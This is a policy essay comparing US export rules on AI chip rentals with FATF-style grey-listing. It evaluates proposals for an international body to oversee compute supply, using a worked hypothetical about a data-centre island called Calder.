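The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. Shipments to American-owned companies are exempt. The rule replaces the much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The earlier framework would have introduced licensing worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled the weights of some advanced models.

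Countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo would each have had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. Once a country had used its allocation, BIS would have refused further exports by default. ByteDance's project alone would have exceeded Malaysia's allocation for all three years. The National Law Review objected that India and the Solomon Islands would have received the same amount. After protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

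The new list has little in common with FATF grey-listing, except that both identify whole jurisdictions as risky and make business with them harder.

| | FATF grey list | American chip list |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Numerical tests based on ratings for laws and results, with some other grounds for review | A "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" |
| Evidence | Usually a published evaluation by experts from several countries | The American government's own assessment |
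| Right of reply | The country comments on drafts, defends itself at the plenary and normally has a year to improve before listing | Anyone may comment for 60 days after the rule takes effect |
| Route off the list | Complete an agreed action plan and pass an on-site visit | Persuade the United States to change its rule |
| Who decides | The plenary, by consensus | The Commerce Secretary, who may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser |
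| Immediate effect | Other governments consider the findings | Exporters need a licence |

None of the five countries is on the FATF's grey list. The FATF assesses how a country handles illicit money, while the United States was concerned about where chips end up, so their assessments can differ. A government on the grey list knows what it must do to leave, but Malaysia could tighten its customs checks, investigate smugglers and force every provider to identify its customers, and still not know whether it had done enough.

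The United States also treats its own companies differently. The five-country licence does not apply to chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, provided that the shipments are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) specifies monthly reports. If Selat and an American cloud company build identical data centres in Johor, Selat's supplier needs a licence and the American company's does not. The exemption is defensible because American prosecutors can reach an American parent company more easily, and the separate rule on Chinese-owned customers still applies to American providers. But it gives those providers a commercial advantage. FATF standards contain no such exemption, so an American bank in Malaysia has to check its customers just as a Malaysian bank does.

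American officials are also watching countries. According to the rule, those that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. Companies involved could go on the Entity List, which restricts what American exporters may sell them. A country can therefore lose trade in unrelated goods for not helping to enforce American law.

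### How governments and companies responded

Singapore's government said in a statement on 16 November that the country was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies using it to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but could facilitate American checks on companies there. Singapore and the United States also agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (Tham, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026).

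In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies over possible false declarations about the purchase of servers. One was Megaspeed, a data-centre company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed in June. Singapore can give the United States only limited help when the two countries do not share an offence. It can prosecute someone for lying in its territory, but supplying a customer that only the United States objects to is not in itself a crime there.

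Wong also played down the effect on trade. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, while companies there used only 1% of the chips, according to Tham's figures from 2025. Wong said most of the rest never enter the country, because suppliers ship them straight to their final destination. A large gap between sales and use is therefore weak evidence of smuggling by itself, but Singapore's own records also contain little information about where the chips went.

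Malaysia had more at stake, having attracted nearly 100 billion US dollars of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after BIS published the rule, the government said data centres would have to comply. It also asked Washington for clarification, began looking into alleged re-exports and promised to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

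Malaysia would have taken years to reach that point through an international standard. The companies were less comfortable. *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reported calls for guidance on the licensing requirements, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) described investors and lenders reassessing projects that depended on Chinese demand.

By December the government had hardened its position. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the rule, which requires the country licence for all companies except American ones. Malaysia can welcome a Chinese-owned data centre but cannot supply it with American chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to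 assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that a few days later Anwar told two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the effects, which could involve tens of thousands of jobs.

China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

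### Acting alone

The best argument for the American approach is that it largely stops customers who are refused in one country from renting in another. If a Malaysian provider turns away a Chinese-owned customer, that customer meets the same rule in Indonesia, Germany or Kenya, as long as the chips are subject to American law. No host country gains by being lax, at least in theory, and nobody has to persuade 200 governments to pass a statute. This works because American companies design most of the advanced chips. BIS can therefore block shipments directly, while the FATF relies on banks to impose consequences on the countries it lists.

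The United States was faster than the FATF only once its rule was written. It had restricted chip sales to China in October 2022 but took just over four years to deal with rentals. The FATF also took four years to move from identifying the risks of cryptocurrency to changing its standard. But the American rule took effect everywhere three days after BIS filed it, and BIS did not have to wait for national parliaments.

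A single government can adopt a rule quickly, but it can also drop it quickly. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after the Biden administration issued it. In January 2026, BIS loosened its policy on sales to China, and in November it tightened the rules on rentals. A provider that builds a costly system for checking customers cannot be confident that the same checks will still be required in three years. Banks, by contrast, have had to identify their customers under the FATF's standard since 1990.

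The way the United States made the rule weakens its legitimacy abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the 132-page rule without prior notice or comment, as American export law allows. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that this was unprecedented in their experience. The governments of the five countries had no formal part in the decision, and other governments may reasonably doubt that a list made this way reflects only the risk of diversion.

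The Treasury helped write a rule that makes data centres abroad investigate who owns their customers, but in the same year it permanently exempted American companies from reporting their own owners. A Chinese group that rents through an American shell company could be as hard for Selat to identify as one that rents through a shell company in the British Virgin Islands.

A slower problem is that American control over compute lasts only while customers cannot get comparable chips elsewhere, and every refused licence gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Chinese chip makers. For now, a provider in Malaysia that wants the best chips has little choice but to buy American ones. If Chinese chips become good enough, it could fill a data centre with them and accept customers that the November rule would have required it to turn away. The United States would then lose its leverage and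 its source of information about those customers.

The rule also has a narrower purpose than the proposals for checking compute customers. It applies mainly according to where a customer's parent company is based, with little regard to what the customer might do. A provider needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese hospital group that wants to train a model for reading X-rays. It does not need one under this rule to rent the same chips to a sect based in Switzerland that wants to design a virus, although older controls on weapons-related uses might apply if the provider knew of the plan. Providers could use many of the same tools, such as ownership checks and capacity counts, to look for dangerous customers of any nationality, but China would be unlikely to help run a system now used mainly to exclude Chinese companies.

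China is building its own national system. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, much as American rules used to leave out rented chips. If both systems are in force, a Malaysian data centre that wants to run a restricted Chinese model on American chips for a Chinese customer may need Beijing's permission for the model and Washington's for the chips.

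## Designs for an international body on compute supply

If both systems take effect, the operator of a data centre in Malaysia will have to satisfy two foreign governments without having a vote in either. Since 2023, researchers have proposed international bodies that would set common rules instead, several of them modelled on the FATF.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed design is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify jurisdictions that regulate AI to an agreed minimum standard. Each government would regulate its own companies. The scheme would exclude military and intelligence systems.

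Under their proposed standard, governments would require licences for AI models above a certain size (they suggest 10^24 operations), for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for the chips they bought, report customers who train large models, and refuse to serve unlicensed AI companies. The duty to refuse would partly fill the empty schedules of the draft compute-supply offence, because a provider would only have to check whether a customer had a licence.

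Members would enforce the standard by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could stop selling those jurisdictions specialised chips. The IAIO could make these bans a condition of certification. Governments often hesitate to punish a rule-breaker because doing so hurts them too, and each would rather leave it to the others. If the bans were already in national law, a government would have to act to avoid punishing a rule-breaker. Trager and colleagues accept that this arrangement could break down if an important market left.

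Trager and colleagues model their proposed trade bans on aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, but it does not ban anyone from flying. The United States can bar a country's airlines if it finds the country falls short of ICAO standards. Ports can likewise detain or turn away ships from states that fail International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits. Trager and colleagues also take from the FATF the idea of rating a country's results as well as its laws.

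They point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But engines, radar and weather forecasts also improved enormously in those 75 years, so the figures are weak evidence of how much ICAO contributed.

### Looser designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. In the least intrusive form of monitoring, states would report on themselves. The organisation could also examine national regulators, as the FATF, ICAO and the IMO do, or send inspectors to large data centres, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does to nuclear sites. States would be less likely to agree to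 more intrusive monitoring.

Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, focuses more on how the FATF grew. The G7 launched its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and published principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI that October. Shankar argues that the process could spread from the G7 to the world as the FATF did, with national AI safety institutes acting as financial intelligence units and regional bodies adapting the standards. The comparison between safety institutes and financial intelligence units is loose, since the institutes mostly test models rather than collect compulsory reports. Shankar concedes that the FATF's lists are not easily applied to AI.

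*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a paper by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes an international body set up without a treaty, because treaties are hard to ratify. The body would start with the G20 and add any state that is home to an AI company above a compute threshold. These companies would have a third of the votes and states the rest.

| Proposal | Taken from the FATF | Taken from aviation and shipping | Pressure on states |
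|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Rating results as well as laws | Audits of national regulators, backed by other states' refusal of entry | Import bans and chip export controls |
| Ho and colleagues | Standards, help with applying them, monitoring of jurisdictions | The same functions, and import limits modelled on flight bans | Access to AI or computing power, import limits |
| Shankar | Growth from a G7 core, national units, regional bodies | Nothing | Possibly limits on access to AI systems or cloud services |
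| SCSP | Peer review of regulators | Nothing | Investors' reaction to a poor review |

Most later proposals draw more on nuclear arms control. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an International AI Agency with a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft text for a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and a plan for reaching that agreement in stages. The regime in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would also follow the IAEA model. It would attest to how much compute each model used but leave enforcement to states.

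Some of these proposals keep part of the financial model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that every jurisdiction impose KYC duties on its cloud providers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines nuclear-style verification with registries, certification and matching national rules, for which it cites the FATF and the World Trade Organization (WTO). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) draws on the WTO for clear dispute settlement and on the World Health Organization for help to poorer countries.

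According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, several of these plans rely on technology that is not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. A body modelled on the FATF could start without this technology, because its assessors would mainly need customs records, ownership files and access to buildings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks governments could introduce in about a year to establish where chips are, who uses them and for what.

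### Who founds it, and whether China joins

The founders of an International AI Organization (IAIO) could move quickly if they wanted to. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization in little more than a month. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the IAIO and use trade to draw in the rest.

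For compute, the obvious founders are the places that make advanced chips and the places that host many of them. The first group includes Taiwan, which China does not accept as a state. The FATF system's regional body for Asia and the Pacific can have both China and "Chinese Taipei" as members because it admits jurisdictions, which need not be states. Including both would be much harder in a treaty organisation open only to states.

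Two rival groupings already exist. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), as well as Brazil and ten African countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions promoting cooperation and global governance, but not inspections or penalties.

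The United States leads the other grouping, Pax Silica, which is meant to secure AI supply chains. Its members include Singapore, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but reports criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the United States. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

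SCSP wanted China in its forum from the start. It argued that even if the members then deadlocked, China would be less likely to organise a rival group under its own rules. China has since founded such a group in Shanghai, which weakens the argument but does not refute it, because the group has not yet had time to write many rules.

The case for waiting to admit China is that it could block decisions and might use the body to learn about American companies. The FATF admitted China only in 2007, 18 years after its founding, but waiting was less risky in finance because Chinese banks needed foreign banks throughout those years. China's need for foreign chips may shrink as its own chip makers improve.

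The two governments can still agree on narrow points. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It therefore seems best to invite China at the start and keep the first standard narrow. Trager and colleagues point out that a group of aligned states could apply stricter rules among themselves at the same time.

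### What the standard contains, and who applies it

A narrow first standard might require each member to:

- make it a crime to supply compute knowingly for weapons of mass destruction, for terrorism or to anyone on a United Nations sanctions list
- have providers identify large customers and their beneficial owners
- keep a register of large chip holdings
- add up each owner's use across providers
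- answer urgent requests from other members within days

Many governments would have little binding law to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places without a leading AI developer and reports that only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law.

The founders would also have to agree on what counts as large. The 10^24 operations that Trager and colleagues suggested would cover far too many customers to check thoroughly. Belfield considers about 10^26 the usual level, but the European Union uses 10^25. Ansari draws a lesson from finance, where regulators adjust reporting thresholds over time. The founders could put the number in an annex and review it every year, so that parliaments would not have to pass a new law each time it changed.

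Under the FATF model, officials from other countries would carry out the assessments. Trager and colleagues would give more of the work to the IAIO's own staff, who could also monitor companies on behalf of small states that lack the expertise. A country like Calder, the invented island with six compute providers, would then not have to train its own inspectors. But if the IAIO inspected Calder's providers and then certified Calder's supervision, it would be assessing its own work. Ansari notes that aviation keeps operators, regulators and accident investigators separate for a similar reason. The IAIO would need separate teams for helping countries supervise providers and for assessing that supervision.

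Trager and colleagues propose that in countries with leading developers, domestic regulators do the close inspection, to keep technical secrets from foreign officials. International assessors would then depend heavily on what the regulator told them, though they could check some of it from outside. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, which its author calls a very raw idea, lists building permits, electricity use, satellite images and job advertisements as signs of a hidden data centre.

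Deciding whom to list is harder. If the body works by consensus, a large member can protect a friendly state from being listed, as Russia's friends did for Russia at the FATF in October 2024. SCSP's weighted votes could instead give one country a majority. Each state's share depends on how many large AI companies it hosts, with a minimum of one vote per state. If two-thirds of those companies were American, the United States and its companies would have close to two-thirds of all the votes, reduced only by the other states' minimum votes. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, which gives them influence without a majority.

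The WTO has a better rule. Its members adopt a dispute ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. A compute body could treat an assessors' recommendation the same way, so that Calder's allies could not block it. No voting rule can stop a determined great power from obstructing an international body, though. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

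A listed country also needs to know how to get off the list. The FATF's method, an agreed action plan followed by a visit, would work for compute if the reward were certain. But Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. A country could carry out every reform, leave the list and still find that the United States would not sell to it. Few governments would undertake reforms on those terms, so the chip-exporting members should promise in advance to lift any restriction based on the listing.

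### A new body or a wider FATF

The FATF could take on the job itself. China, the United States, Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore are already members, its regional bodies cover most other countries, and ministers could widen its mandate again. It could start from Recommendation 7, which may already forbid renting chips to listed weapons programmes.

The FATF's delegations come largely from finance ministries. Its assessors are already in short supply, and few of them could tell whether a provider had counted chip-hours correctly. A country's compute rating would also affect its access to foreign banks. If Malaysia risked the grey list over its data centres, its importers and migrant workers could suffer for the failings of six or seven technology companies. Members that disagree about chips might let the dispute affect decisions on terrorist financing, which also require consensus.

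A new body could choose members and experts suited to overseeing compute supply, but it would have no regional network, trained assessors or reputation. Without its own means of pressure, it might resemble the FATF of 1990 more than the FATF of today.

It seems sensible for a small new body to handle chips and compute and for the FATF to handle the money. Without a new mandate, the FATF could publish guidance on payments for rented compute and keep pressing for better company-ownership registers, which compute providers need as much as banks do.

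### Substitutes for the fear of losing dollars

Bank pressure works because nearly every economy needs to make payments in dollars, and because banks apply it to protect their own profits, without waiting for government orders. The proposals for AI offer three main substitutes for this pressure.

| Substitute | Who controls it | Can a rival supplier defeat it? | Harm to the state that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
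| Chip supply | The United States above all, with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Not yet for the best chips, but Chinese chip makers might | Lost sales, which may go to those rivals |
| Large cloud companies | A few companies, mainly American and Chinese, and their governments | Yes, for most uses | Lost revenue and lasting distrust among foreign customers |
| Market access for AI products | The largest importers, including the United States, the European Union and China | Yes, if another large market stays open | Fewer products, higher prices and possible retaliation |

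Restricting chip supply is the closest equivalent to pressure from banks. Few countries control that supply, and they already coordinate to some extent. Japan and South Korea signed the November declaration, and the Netherlands was expected to follow, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026). However, a data centre that can't buy new chips goes on earning from its old ones for years, whereas a bank is harmed the same day it loses its dollar account. Data centres can also stockpile chips. If the compute body copied the FATF's one-year observation period, a country expecting to be listed could spend the year importing all the chips it could afford.

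Shankar suggests limiting access to cloud services, but that would do little to a data-centre hub, which sells computing power and has no need to rent it. It would instead hurt the country's hospitals, shops and universities, which have no influence over data centres. A variant, in which the large cloud companies refuse to build or lease data centres there, would hurt the hub itself because it might lose its biggest tenants.

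Market access has the longest record, in aviation, but it fits AI less well. Inspectors can examine a foreign airliner when it lands, but nobody can tell from a finished model where its developer trained it. The ban that Trager and colleagues describe would also be extremely broad, because it covers goods whose supply chains include AI, which by now could mean almost any goods. They argue that trade law allows such bans for safety or essential security, provided that governments do not discriminate arbitrarily, but China would probably dispute that.

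Researchers also disagree about whether developers change a model to suit one market. Schwab and colleagues describe both positions. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and add the European paperwork only for European customers. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market costs too much. A rule about where training took place would avoid part of this dispute, because a developer could not comply through paperwork alone and would have to train the model again somewhere else. That gives a company that wants to sell in Europe a reason to avoid a listed hub, but it would not deter a group with nothing to sell, such as a sect designing a virus.

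None of the three works automatically, as pressure from banks does, because a government has to decide on each refusal and bear the cost. Banks may still provide the closest thing to automatic pressure. Data centres cost billions, most of it borrowed, and lenders in Malaysia began to reassess projects within weeks of the November rule. A listing that threatened a hub's future chip supply could raise the interest on its loans before anyone refused it chips.

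### Calder on the list

Suppose the compute body exists and Calder has received the ratings described earlier, two of them low. The body gives Calder six months to improve and holds its chip imports at their usual level so that it can't stockpile. Calder's government announces a task force, but after six months it still can't account for the 3,500 missing chips, and the body's members list Calder.

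The chip-exporting members stop licensing new shipments, except for spare parts. A cloud company postpones a data centre on the island, and two banks ask for higher interest rates. Calder's six providers, who had opposed customer checks, now ask the government what it plans to do.

They earn 1.5 billion dollars a year and had planned to add 30,000 chips, which would bring in another 900 million. Against that, customers worth 300 million a year refuse to reveal their owners and would leave if real checks began.

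If Calder reforms, it loses the secretive customers, gets the new chips and ends up with 2.1 billion a year. The action plan requires it to trace the missing chips, identify the owner behind every large customer, inspect without warning and answer urgent requests within five days. A year later, a visiting team counts chips in two data centres and sends a fictitious customer to all six providers. All six ask for identification, and Calder comes off the list.

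Calder could also defect by accepting a Chinese supplier's offer of 30,000 chips with no questions about customers. It would get 1.95 billion a year if those chips earned half as much as the American ones would have, and 2.22 billion if they earned 80% as much. On these figures, defecting brings in more than reform only if the Chinese chips earn more than two-thirds as much as the American ones would have.

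The calculation leaves out a lot, including the price of the chips and the goodwill of Calder's neighbours, but it shows that the pressure can fail well before the rival's chips are as good as American ones. It also shows that the members could make defection less attractive by barring models trained in Calder from their markets, which would lower the earnings of the new chips, or by helping to pay for the reforms. If Calder defects anyway, the members will no longer be able to monitor its customers, including some they could have monitored before the listing.

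### Four objections

The FATF could target terrorism, which almost every government could condemn, but a body on compute would have no similar common enemy. Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. SCSP replies that states share an interest in keeping AI tools from criminals and terrorists, and Trager and colleagues add that none of the great powers wants smaller actors to be able to threaten it. This seems right, and the FATF also began with one narrow crime. But these shared interests only support a body that deals with private groups, and China would still have no reason to help keep Chinese companies away from American chips.

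Another objection is that governments would be policing themselves, because they build powerful AI or depend on the companies that do. Trager and colleagues answer that most development is private, and cite estimates that the American government invested about 3 billion dollars in AI in 2022 while American companies invested about 47 billion. They would leave military systems to other agreements. The figures are old, though, and a government that sees its leading company as a national asset, even a private one, may be reluctant to supervise it strictly. Members could also label civilian chips as military to avoid checks, so they should at least declare how many chips they exempt.

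Smaller states may also suspect that the body would serve the country that designs the chips. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has given them grounds, saying in a talk at the Hudson Institute that "we must ensure American-led systems are the global default". The Chinese reply to the November declaration, Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), shows its suspicion in the title. Defenders can point to safeguards such as published ratings and board seats reserved for states without leading developers. The most convincing safeguard would be to evaluate the United States first and publish the result, including its low mark for company ownership. The United States might refuse, and without its support the body could apply little pressure. The body probably cannot exist without giving the United States some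 advantage.

The last objection is that the FATF model is too slow. The FATF took years to get its cryptocurrency rules enforced, and its evaluations come about six years apart. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at one evaluation would take 10^23 at the next. A developer could then train it in 90 days on about 33 H100s instead of 32,500.

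Ho and colleagues suggest working with faster expert bodies, and Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO's technical staff revise standards regularly. Yearly chip counts and test purchases would also help. These measures can keep the rules up to date for the largest training runs, but no supplier can investigate everyone who wants 33 chips. Ansari adds that people can run freely available models on their own machines without a provider. The body could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by perhaps a few years after the first developer reaches it, and governments would have to use that time to prepare defences.
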